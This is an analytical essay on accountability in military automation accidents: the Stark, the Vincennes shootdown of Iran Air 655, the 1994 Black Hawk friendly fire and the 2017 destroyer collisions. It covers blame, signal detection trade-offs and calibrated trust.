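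Sharp's review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, chose a disciplinary hearing instead and gave both men letters of reprimand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. He cited how unexpected the attack was, the strain trials would put on the families, and the two officers' heroism in saving the burning ship. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which cost him about $100,000 in expected retirement pay. Moncrief resigned and lost any right to a pension.

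The Stark fits Elish's concept poorly because Moncrief and Brindel had much more control than the Patriot crews would have in 2003. Moncrief had the track on his radar for about nine minutes before the first missile launch. He had the authority to issue a warning, and a subordinate asked to send one. Brindel was responsible for a watch with empty stations. Some of the causes lay with their superiors, including the way commanders had described the threat. The Chief of Naval Operations wrote that the investigation was right to focus on the ship while others examined the chain of command.

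### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers able to track many targets at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, its crew were in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when an Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's missiles hit the Airbus seven minutes after takeoff.

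Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The U.S. Department of Defense published his report, with his superiors' comments, as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

The crew's belief that the aircraft was a fighter began with an IFF reading. The Airbus replied throughout on a mode that civil aircraft use, but an operator's screen also briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner's track as it took off, but the IFF set's listening area did not follow the track. He had to move it by hand, and it stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The crew labelled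 the track an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. When it was about 15 miles away, a petty officer who relayed information about tracks began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. By the end he was shouting. The tapes show that the airliner climbed continuously. The officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the altitude on his own console. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

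Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously rejected any data that did not fit. This is plausible, but nobody could test it. The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had ended, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

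He also offered the simpler explanation that either listeners mistook the range the petty officer read out for altitude, or the petty officer confused the two figures himself. This would explain why the reports had the aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per mile. If someone reads each mile of range as a thousand feet, an aircraft closing from eleven miles to ten seems to drop from 11,000 feet to 10,000. The match does not prove that this happened, but it makes the error look less like a hallucination and more like a slip that a better display could have prevented.

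### A system that worked as designed

Fogarty judged that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. A small read-out at each console gave the altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out because his operators had more training in it. He therefore learned the aircraft's altitude only by voice, during a gun battle.

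Fogarty therefore recommended reconsidering the design of the large display so that it could show altitude, and finding a way to make the IFF set follow the selected track. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further in his endorsement in the U.S. Department of Defense report. He wanted the screen to indicate whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and suggested more work on displays to help captains make rapid decisions. He also held that Aegis had performed as designed, which is consistent with his call for better displays because a system can meet its specification and still present vital information badly.

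The Vincennes crew trusted a misleading IFF reading and disregarded a correct altitude reading, minutes apart. Only the second error was a case of relying too little on automation.

It is also unclear how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. If Crowe was right, a perfect display might not have prevented the shootdown, and the petty officer's mistake matters less in assigning blame.

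Decisions made before the aircraft took off had also made the outcome more likely. Task force instructions told ships to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered his staff to correct these instructions afterwards. Ships had too little current information on commercial traffic, in a region with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Rogers had reorganised his watch for the Gulf, seating his best air defence officer beside him and putting an inexperienced one in that officer's old post. Crist thought this had removed a check on the information, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it. The radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

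### The censure and its withdrawal

Press accounts blamed the crew before the report came out. After a leak, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described overwrought sailors who had misread the radar data. The leak corrected an error by the Pentagon's leadership. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

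Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any US personnel. Crist nevertheless issued a letter of censure to the air defence officer who had passed on the reports without checking them. The letter was "non-punitive", so it would stay out of the officer's record. Crowe advised against it because he saw no culpability, and he argued that such a letter is meant to be a private lesson, which publicity had made impossible. On 19 August 1988 the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, ordered Crist to withdraw it.

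Crist's criticism had some merit. The correct figure was on the console in front of the officer, and the rising panic in the reports was a reason to check it. But the officer was also handling radio traffic with the task force, and Fogarty thought this had reduced his ability to judge the aircraft's identity and flight path for himself.

No sailor or officer faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The testing implied that the operators' temperament was part of the problem. Crowe held Iran principally responsible and called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency or answer the ship "significantly negligent". Fogarty was milder about the dead pilots and thought they had probably not been listening to that frequency, because they were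 busy with the climb and talking to air traffic control.

The Vincennes case also only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The published account emphasised human error and found no fault with the machine, but the senior officers who wrote it protected the crew from punishment.

### The double bind

The lesson of the altitude reading in 1988 was to believe the console over the people in the room, since an Aegis officer who had believed his screen over several colleagues would have been right. General Vane later criticised Patriot crews for trusting their consoles too much. A Patriot officer who believed his screen over his own doubts in 2003 would have been wrong, although his decision would have looked the same as the Aegis officer's before anyone knew the outcome.

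The two cases come from different services, and there is no evidence that any one crew received both instructions. The bind therefore arises when people judge crews afterwards, because an investigator can find a warning against whichever error the operator made.

After the attack on the Stark, commanders received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark as one of 16 reasons for Rogers's decision to fire fourteen months later. The attack cannot fully explain that decision, but the crew of the Vincennes knew that sailors on the Stark had died after their crew waited to fire.

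In hindsight, it is easy to forget that each choice had seemed reasonable. An officer who assumed that an Iraqi pilot would fly past an American ship had been right every time before 17 May 1987. However, the dilemma does not excuse everyone who faces it. It is hardest when the operator must choose between firing and holding fire. Much of what the Stark's officers failed to do was easy and reversible, such as sending a warning, turning the ship or filling the empty stations. The crew of the Coontz did most of this without firing on anyone.

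### Why reducing one error increases the other

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes the trade-off precisely. Suppose a crew could sum up all the evidence that an aircraft is attacking in a single number. For harmless aircraft the number varies around 0, and for attackers it varies around a higher value, *d′* ("d-prime"), in both cases along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The crew fires when the number exceeds a threshold, *t*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then

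- the chance of shooting at a harmless aircraft is 1 − Φ(*t*), and
- the chance of missing an attacker is Φ(*t* − *d′*).

Lowering *t* reduces the second number and increases the first. Only a larger *d′*, meaning evidence that separates attackers from harmless aircraft more clearly, can reduce both. The values below are illustrative and do not estimate how either ship performed.

| Quality of the evidence | Threshold for firing | Attackers missed | Harmless aircraft shot at |
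|---|---|---|---|
| *d′* = 2 | High (*t* = 2) | 50% | 2% |
| *d′* = 2 | Middle (*t* = 1) | 16% | 16% |
| *d′* = 2 | Low (*t* = 0.5) | 7% | 31% |
| *d′* = 3 | Middle (*t* = 1.5) | 7% | 7% |

Moving from the first row to the third is like a navy telling its crews to fire sooner. In the last row, the crew misses as few attackers as in the third but shoots at less than a quarter as many harmless aircraft.

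The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and how bad each error would be. If *p* is the share of approaching aircraft that are attacking, *F* the cost of shooting down a harmless one and *M* the cost of missing an attacker, the crew should fire only when the evidence is more than

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*)

times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft. If one aircraft in 1,000 is an attacker and the two errors are equally bad, the evidence must favour an attack by about 1,000 to one. If the crew thinks that losing the ship would be ten times worse, 100 to one is enough. A warning of an attack around the 4 July holiday, such as the Vincennes received, raises *p* and lowers the threshold further. The Patriot crews in Iraq needed the opposite adjustment.

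Trust in a machine involves the same trade-off. The more a crew trusts an alarm, the less further evidence it needs before acting, so it will act on more false alarms and ignore fewer real ones. An alarm's settings can also affect how the crew responds to it. The designers of the Stark's missile receiver had set its alarm to miss very little, which led the operator to silence it.

In signal detection terms, the revised rules after the Stark lowered the threshold for firing without improving the evidence. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement after the Vincennes. His proposals on altitude, IFF and commercial flights were meant to raise *d′*, the ability to tell hostile aircraft from others.

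### Can operators calibrate their trust?

An obvious objection to the double bind is that crews need only calibrated trust. This means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the circumstances deserves, rather than always or never believing it.

Rare failures make it hard for operators to learn how reliable a system is. An operator who has watched a system get *n* cases right in a row can rule out only error rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 correct tracks, the system might still be wrong once in 100 times or once in a million. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct tracks, and that record might still be a poor guide to the system's error rate in a different war.

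Experiments also suggest that people grow less watchful when a machine is consistently reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a flight simulation in which they steered, managed fuel and supervised an automatic monitor that sometimes missed faults. After about 20 minutes, those whose monitor had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose monitor alternated between high and low reliability. When supervising the monitor was their only task, people caught its failures efficiently in both conditions. The crew of the Vincennes had to supervise its automated systems while fighting a gun battle.

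Rarity has a similar effect on searches without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people missed many more targets when targets appeared in only 1–2% of images than when they appeared in half. In signal detection terms, people's threshold for reporting a target had shifted, but their ability to distinguish targets had not changed. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed. Short bursts of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and people kept the better threshold when targets became rare again.

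More recently, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. With well-calibrated trust, people would defer to the AI where it was better and overrule it where they were better, so the combination should at least match the better partner. The tasks included medical diagnosis and demand forecasting, so the result transfers to air defence only loosely, but it does show that poor calibration is common even outside combat.

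It is therefore fair to expect calibrated trust from crews only if they have practised on the failures they are supposed to catch. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises fly airliner flight paths and use airliner IFF codes, so that crews would have to tell them from attackers. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no such training.

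## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq and its single court-martial

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. It was the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft since the end of the Cold War, according to Newdick's *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (2026). The weather was clear, and the crew of a US radar aircraft was monitoring the area. Military commands investigated 14 officers, but only Captain Jim Wang, who supervised controllers on the radar aircraft, stood trial. A court-martial acquitted him.

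Much of the public record comes from *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff interviewed more than 160 people, but their task was to review the military's investigations, not repeat them.

### The shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States, Britain, France and Turkey barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect the Kurds there. Fighters searched this no-fly zone each day before other aircraft entered. U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials and supplies to Kurdish areas. The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane that circled over Turkey, tracked the coalition's aircraft and warned them of threats.

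Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reconstructed the morning's events with her colleagues Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. By their account, the helicopter crews reported to the AWACS on entering the zone and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq. Half an hour later they reported leaving for Irbil, much deeper in the zone.

Two F-15s entered the no-fly zone about an hour after the helicopters first did. Captain Eric Wickson led, and his wingman was his squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May. Within two minutes, Wickson's radar detected something flying low and slow. He reported it, and the AWACS crew replied that they had no radar contact there. He queried its IFF, got no lasting friendly reply and reported it again. This time a controller confirmed radar returns there but did not say they might be friendly.

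Each pilot flew past the helicopters once. Wickson took them for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. He told the AWACS crew that he was engaging, then shot down one helicopter. May shot down the other on Wickson's instruction.

The AWACS picked up the helicopters' IFF replies intermittently from about seven minutes before the shootdown, then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

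### The barriers that failed

IFF should have identified the helicopters as friendly before the pilots saw them. The unencrypted signal, Mode 1, had one code for inside the zone and another for outside it, and the Black Hawks were sending the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did this and that nobody had corrected them. On the encrypted Mode 4, Wickson saw a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. He first described this as a positive reply, but nine days later he called it an anomaly. Investigators never explained the brief signal. The Airspace Control Order, which applied to all crews in the operation, listed Modes 2 and 4 as the main ways to identify friendly aircraft. The helicopters were sending the correct Mode 2 code, but Wickson had briefed that the fighters would use Modes 1 and 4.

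The F-15 pilots also did not expect friendly aircraft in the zone. The rules barred coalition aircraft from entering before the fighters had searched it. Commanders had exempted the Black Hawks' frequent trips to Zakhu, but nobody told the fighter pilots. The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters "as required", without times. Because its pilots sometimes flew low, the F-16 squadron made sure to get the helicopters' flight details, but the F-15 squadron never did. The task force's commander flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter times at their briefings and assumed that every squadron got them.

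The helicopter crews could not hear the fighter pilots because their radios were still on the frequency for aircraft travelling to and from the zone. Six months earlier, Black Hawk pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios only after the shootdown.

The pilots' last check before firing was to identify the helicopters by sight. Wickson told GAO that his visual identification lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds", and May put his at two to three. The accident investigation board found that neither pilot was likely to have seen the helicopters' markings at that speed, height and distance. Their training had covered Army helicopters only briefly, with photographs taken from the ground. None showed a Black Hawk with wing-mounted fuel tanks, which both helicopters carried and which made them look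 more like armed Hinds.

### Inside the AWACS

Someone on the AWACS could have stopped the attack by radio. An en-route controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and a zone controller handled those inside it. The helicopters should have passed from the first to the second, but crews had got used to leaving them with the en-route controller because helicopters normally stayed near the border. The zone controller therefore did not know that they were in his area. The en-route controller knew, but thought they were still near the edge. The helicopter pilots had reported heading for "Lima", and he did not know that this meant Irbil. When the helicopters flew into the mountains, their signals faded and the "H" that marked them disappeared from the screens.

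Responsibility for unidentified aircraft was also unclear. According to Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the zone controller believed she was covering his area too.

It was the crew's first day working together. They had done one simulator session instead of the required two, using out-of-date maps and a list of friendly aircraft that included no Black Hawks. The mission crew commander had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified. These details come from the opinion of the accident board's president, Major General James Andrus, which the printed edition of GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* reproduces in full. Two experienced airmen were aboard to guide the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had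 gone to the rest area, where he read and napped.

The AWACS also carried an officer, the airborne command element, who represented the air commander and could order fighters to break off. He knew about the interception but did not intervene. He testified that he was considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap and had not expected the pilots to fire so soon.

Several of the fixes were simple. The next day, commanders began listing helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, fitting the Black Hawks with radios that could reach the fighters, and requiring a spoken check of Mode 4 before any aircraft entered the zone. They also had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades.

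### Charges and sanctions

Two commands handled the cases separately. The inquiry into the AWACS officers took new testimony, and its staff flew in an AWACS and watched simulated missions. It led to charges of dereliction of duty against five officers, and 48 witnesses testified at the pre-trial hearing. The inquiry officer decided against negligent homicide charges because he considered the pilots' misidentification an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". That reasoning is odd, because the AWACS crew were there partly to prevent misidentification.

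The pilots' own wing commander ran the other inquiry, which relied entirely on the accident board's evidence. He charged May with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but did not charge Wickson. The crucial exchange came after Wickson's pass, when he asked May to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds and May answered "Tally two". The wing commander concluded that this answer had reasonably led Wickson to believe that May had also identified them as Hinds. May said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

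At May's hearing the prosecution called one witness, Wickson, who testified under immunity. The investigating officer concluded that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered, which would have relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters, so he recommended dropping the charges. A different official had excused Wickson because of what May said.

Of the five AWACS officers, only Wang went to trial. Leveson and colleagues describe the charge as negligent homicide, but GAO records it as dereliction of duty. Wang argued that his screen had not identified the helicopters as friendly. He said the crew had removed the stray helicopter symbol because it no longer matched a live signal and could have misled commanders on the ground, who were watching the same picture. But the surveillance officer had placed an arrow on Wang's screen to ask about the symbol. Wang did not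 respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

In August 1995, the Air Force Chief of Staff announced further sanctions after finding that several officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. The Secretary of the Air Force had asked for a review in late July, and a House committee had held a hearing soon afterwards, six days before the announcement. The table shows what happened to the two pilots and the five charged officers on the AWACS.

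| Officer | Charge | First outcome | Added in August 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Eric Wickson, lead F-15 pilot | None | Reprimand | Disqualified from aviation service for 3 years |
| Lt Col Randy May, wingman | Negligent homicide, dereliction of duty | Charges dropped, reprimand | Disqualified from aviation service for 3 years |
| Captain Jim Wang, AWACS senior director | Dereliction of duty | Acquitted | Barred from controlling aircraft for at least 3 years |
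| Joseph Halcli, en-route controller | Dereliction of duty | Reprimand | Barred from controlling aircraft for at least 3 years |
| Ricky Wilson, zone controller | Dereliction of duty | Reprimand | Recommendation that he not control aircraft for at least 3 years |
| AWACS mission crew commander | Dereliction of duty | Reprimand | None |
| Airborne command element | Dereliction of duty | Reprimand | None |

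The August sanctions went further than a February 1995 review, in which boards of pilots had recommended that Wickson and May remain qualified to fly. Their commanders had planned to make Wickson an instructor. Wang was acquitted but received much the same sanction as controllers who had never stood trial. Wilson had been a second lieutenant, the lowest officer rank, at the time of the shootdown. He fared worse in August than the mission crew commander, who had overall responsibility and was not currently qualified.

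Some higher-ranking officers were also sanctioned. The task force's commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, received a letter of admonition, lost his command and later received a negative evaluation on his record. The air commander also received one. Two senior officers of the operation had faced dereliction charges, but these never reached a hearing. The AWACS squadron's commander retired, although he had been selected for promotion. In the Patriot cases of 2003, by contrast, no senior commander appears to have been penalized.

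### What GAO found missing

The accident board heard 137 witnesses in six weeks. GAO judged its investigation extensive and found that it had met its legal purpose, but criticised omissions and errors in the report. The board did not discuss the pilots' duty to report an unidentified aircraft to the officer serving as airborne command element. It also accepted a former air commander's claim that this officer had no decision-making authority, although better-placed witnesses had contradicted him. Andrus attributed the missing Mode 1 reply to the Black Hawks' wrong code. A later Air Force analysis showed that the F-15s should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code, at the settings the pilots had described for some of their queries.

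All three points made the pilots look better, and the last put part of the fault on the dead helicopter crews. This is the reverse of what Elish describes, because the official account understated what the operators had done. The board's legal adviser said operations had deteriorated so far that the board turned its attention to command and control. GAO concluded that a fuller report could have influenced the later disciplinary decisions but would not have changed the board's finding that a chain of events caused the shootdown.

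GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the charges, but it could not rule this out because the Department of Defense refused to let it interview the officers who had decided on them.

### The case against the pilots

The strongest argument for individual blame is that Wickson and May broke a rule they had read. The Airspace Control Order told crews to report "any intercept run on an 'Unidentified aircraft'" to the airborne command element. The rule was meant to slow an encounter down so that commanders could check it. Commanders had repeated the rule about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots chasing an Iraqi aircraft initially ignored orders to break off. The director of air operations then told the F-15 representative that the airborne command element's word was final.

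The pilots also had time. The helicopters were slow, were flying away from the Kurdish security zone and posed no threat to the fighters. The mission director said that the F-15s could have returned to Turkey, refuelled and still caught them before they left the no-fly zone. Letting a real Hind go would have done little harm, so the decision rule in the previous section required the pilots to have very strong evidence before firing. Wickson admitted that he had seen no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters might have been Syrian or Iranian. May told GAO, "We should have taken another pass".

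Pilkington thought the F-15 pilots were in a hurry because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and the rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had become intense. Nobody proved this theory about their motive, and Pilkington, as a commander, had his own record to defend.

In the pilots' defence, they told the AWACS about the contact twice while the airborne command element was listening. The board's legal adviser suggested that calling the command element separately "may not have been common practice". GAO could not establish that May had attended the meeting where the director repeated the rule, though officials said that all the fighter pilots knew about it. Andrus wrote that Wickson had acted within the rules of engagement. But none of this explains why the pilots fired after one look each, and the evidence supports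 holding both men substantially responsible.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, then a US Army officer, wrote his doctoral thesis on the shootdown and published it as *Friendly Fire* (2000). He attributes it to practical drift, the slow separation of what people do from what the rules say. Planners write rules for situations where units depend closely on one another. On most days the units barely affect each other and following every rule seems a waste of effort, so each unit adopts habits that suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the habits as normal practice. Then one day the units do depend on each other, and each follows its own habits while assuming the others are following the rules.

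The habits of the Black Hawk and AWACS crews fit this well. The Black Hawk crews kept using the identification code for outside the zone, and the AWACS crews left the helicopters with the en-route controller. These habits did no harm while the helicopters stayed near the border. On 14 April the helicopters flew deep into the zone, where the F-15 pilots assumed no friendly aircraft could have arrived before them.

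A court-martial decides whether one defendant neglected a duty. According to Snook, much of what looked like neglect was normal practice, which Wang's crew had inherited from earlier crews and no single person had chosen. A court can find that following such a practice is not a crime, but it cannot try the practice itself.

Practical drift explains the pilots' conduct less well because it involves people gradually abandoning rules without anyone noticing. Here, commanders had noticed that F-15 pilots were ignoring the airborne command element and had restated the rule a week before the shootdown.

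### Leveson's control structure

Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In her method, the analyst first sets out the chain of control, which here ran from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down through the task force and the AWACS to the pilots. For each level, the analyst writes down what people there had to ensure to keep the system safe, then looks for why they failed. Their orders may have been missing or wrong, their picture of the situation may have been out of date, or two people may each have thought the other was in charge.

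Looking only at the pilots, the Black Hawk crews seem to be at fault for not switching to the zone's radio frequency. But their radios lacked the F-15s' anti-jamming equipment, so even on that frequency they could have talked to the fighters only if the F-15 pilots had switched to an ordinary mode. The Airspace Control Order listed the aircraft for which fighter pilots had to do this, and the Black Hawks were not on the list. Pilkington had been told that keeping the helicopters on the other frequency was a safety measure. The fault therefore lay higher up, with those who had approved the arrangement without changing the fighters' instructions to match.

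The same reasoning applies to discipline. Leveson and colleagues list the F-15 pilots' haste and failure to report among the causes, along with the commanders' failure to control undisciplined flying. The GAO report supports the point about the commanders. Before the shootdown, the F-15s had been involved in several close calls and unsafe take-offs. Pilkington had repeatedly asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but the command that supplied the pilots told him it could not spare one, though it found one after the shootdown.

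*Engineering a Safer World* rejects the idea of a single root cause and acknowledges that its kind of analysis will probably not help in lawsuits, because it does not assign blame. A court could judge Wang's conduct, but not a lack of coordination between the Army and the Air Force that no single officer had caused. For example, a 1991 reorganisation removed the officer who had linked the two services, and nobody took over his duties.

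The method also has a drawback. An Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes, and a list that long makes it easy to treat a missing liaison officer and a missile launch as equal contributions. This matters little for Leveson's aim, which is prevention. But anyone deciding on punishment still has to ask who could most easily have avoided the deaths, and the pilots could have done so more easily than most.

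### A loose fit with the moral crumple zone

This case fits Elish's concept only loosely because no machine chose the target. Patriot's software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile in 2003, whereas in 1994 the radars, IFF sets and AWACS screens gave people information, some of it incomplete, and Wickson decided by eye that the helicopters were hostile. He and May could have flown past again, asked for advice or left, and it is hard to describe operators with that much control as a crumple zone.

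MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* quotes Leveson's remark that human operators are "most likely to be blamed for an accident". That was true here, but Wang, the operator who was court-martialed, was further from the weapons than the two pilots who fired them. He comes closer to Elish's description because he could not fire weapons or see the helicopters, and his screen no longer showed the symbol that marked them. He still had some responsibility, since he could have asked his controllers what the symbol had been or warned the fighters that Black Hawks were flying that day.

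It is harder to say whom Wang's prosecution protected. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the technology, but the AWACS radar's reputation was not at stake. If the trial protected anyone, it was the pilots and commanders. That would make Wang a scapegoat, although there is no evidence that anyone chose him for that purpose. The Air Force benefited from a focus on individuals. Its special task force attributed the shootdown to two breakdowns in individual crew performance and found no wider problem in the service, but it also recommended retraining and recertifying every AWACS crew.

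## The 2017 USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collisions and the charges that followed

Two collisions killed 17 US sailors in the summer of 2017. The destroyer USS Fitzgerald and a container ship collided off Japan on 17 June, and USS John S. McCain, a destroyer of the same class, and a tanker collided near Singapore on 21 August. Neither collision involved a weapon, but they are relevant here because the US Navy brought criminal charges against officers of both ships, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed to the Navy's own training and supervision and, on the McCain, to the design of the controls. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents and does not assign blame.

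### How the McCain's crew lost its steering

The McCain's crew thought they had lost control of the rudder, but control had only moved to another console on the bridge. Nothing in the steering had broken, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), whose findings the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted.

The crew steered the ship and set its engines from touch-screen consoles. Two stations, the helm and the lee helm, could each control the rudder, the engines or both. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had the crew divide the work shortly before the collision. The helm was to keep steering while the lee helm took over the throttles.

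Someone transferred steering control along with throttle control. Soule, summarizing the NTSB's analysis, notes that it is unclear who did it. Both the lee helmsman and the petty officer supervising the bridge's enlisted sailors reported that they had been transferring only throttle control.

The helmsman noticed that he no longer controlled the rudder and reported a loss of steering. The ship needed some right rudder to hold its course, but nobody applied it because nobody knew that the lee helm now had the steering. The McCain began to turn left, towards the tanker Alnic MC, which it was overtaking. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision*, Sanchez then ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, and the lee helmsman pulled back the throttle for only the left propeller. Nobody had linked, or "ganged", the two throttles to move together, so the right propeller kept turning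 faster than the left one and swung the ship left more quickly. Three minutes later a sailor in the steering compartment at the stern took control, and a mistaken rudder movement there briefly pushed the ship further left. The ships collided at 05:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

Pressing one emergency button would have given the crew their steering back, and the NTSB thought it would probably have prevented the collision. The safety consultant Paradies (2019) explains that nobody pressed it because the officer in charge of the bridge believed it only switched the steering to manual mode. She thought the steering was already in manual mode, so she skipped that step of the emergency procedure.

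### What the design and training contributed

The mistake was possible because the McCain was running in "backup manual" mode, which turned off computer assistance and, apparently without the crew's knowledge, removed a safeguard on transfers. One station could therefore take the steering from another without anyone at the other station agreeing. According to Gizmodo's *Report on 2017 Destroyer Crash*, Sanchez told the NTSB that captains on the McCain and other destroyers commonly used the mode because it linked the console more directly to the steering and his crew was more comfortable with it.

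The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and sailors could qualify for the watch without showing that they could do it. An 18-year-old was at the helm. Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision* reported that Sanchez later admitted nobody had properly trained him on the system.

The touch screens also made it harder to tell how the throttles were set. A sailor with a physical lever in each hand can feel that one is further forward than the other. The NTSB found that physical throttles make it easier to tell whether the propellers are turning at the same speed, Task & Purpose reported. On the McCain, the lee helmsman had to read this from the display. The display was hard enough to read that, for *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, ProPublica's reporters had to interview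 a former Navy technician and a McCain watchstander to work out which of dozens of on-screen buttons would have been on or off that morning. Both the consoles and the software varied from ship to ship, so experience on one destroyer might not carry over to the next.

The McCain collision resembles the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown more than the other Patriot case. The people using the software lost track of which mode it was in or which console was in control, then gave orders that would have made sense if the system had been in the state they imagined. The software made no error about the outside world. However, Sanchez had chosen the mode and when to divide the controls, so the design was not the only cause of the crew's trouble.

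### The Fitzgerald: tired watchkeepers and unused radar

Confusing controls played little part in the Fitzgerald collision. The officers had time and working radar, but they misjudged one ship and missed others. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020) reconstructed the events of that night from interviews and the electronic records of three ships.

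The crew had spent 16 June loading ammunition and practising helicopter and small-boat operations until 23:03. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, then went to his cabin after doubling the distance the ship could stray from its planned track before the officer in charge of the bridge, Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock, had to call him. He told investigators that he wanted to give her more room to avoid traffic so that he could get more sleep. His second-in-command, who did not trust Coppock but had not told Benson, left half an hour later.

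Coppock had been up since 04:00 and had slept for about an hour before her watch began at 22:00. Around 01:08 she saw two ships on radar, 12 miles away on the right. The international rules for preventing collisions required the Fitzgerald to give way to them. Its radar plotting computer later predicted that the nearer one, the ACX Crystal, would pass three quarters of a mile behind the Fitzgerald. Benson's standing orders required her to call him about any ship due to pass within three miles, but Coppock planned to report it afterwards. Her assistant suggested slowing down, but Coppock thought that would make things worse. She considered turning right but worried about heading for land, which was more than eight miles away.

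At 01:22 someone ordered a turn from 190 to 200 degrees, and investigators never found out why. Without the turn, the Fitzgerald would have passed about half a mile ahead of the ACX Crystal. The 10-degree change moved the ship about 0.4 miles sideways, most of that margin, in the six and a half minutes between the end of the turn and the collision, at a speed of about 22 knots. About a minute before impact, Coppock realised they would not clear the other ship. She ordered a hard right turn, cancelled it, and ordered hard left and full speed. Nobody sounded an alarm. Seven sailors drowned in their sleeping quarters.

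The team in the combat information center should have provided a second check by tracking nearby ships. Its main surface radar was cluttered, but the sailors using it did not switch to the bridge's radar or tell their superiors so that a technician could look at it. The same tracks were available on another console in the room. The sailor working the night-vision camera was so tired that his supervisor made him stand up. Lieutenant Natalie Combs, the officer in charge there, did not enforce Benson's order that her team report close contacts.

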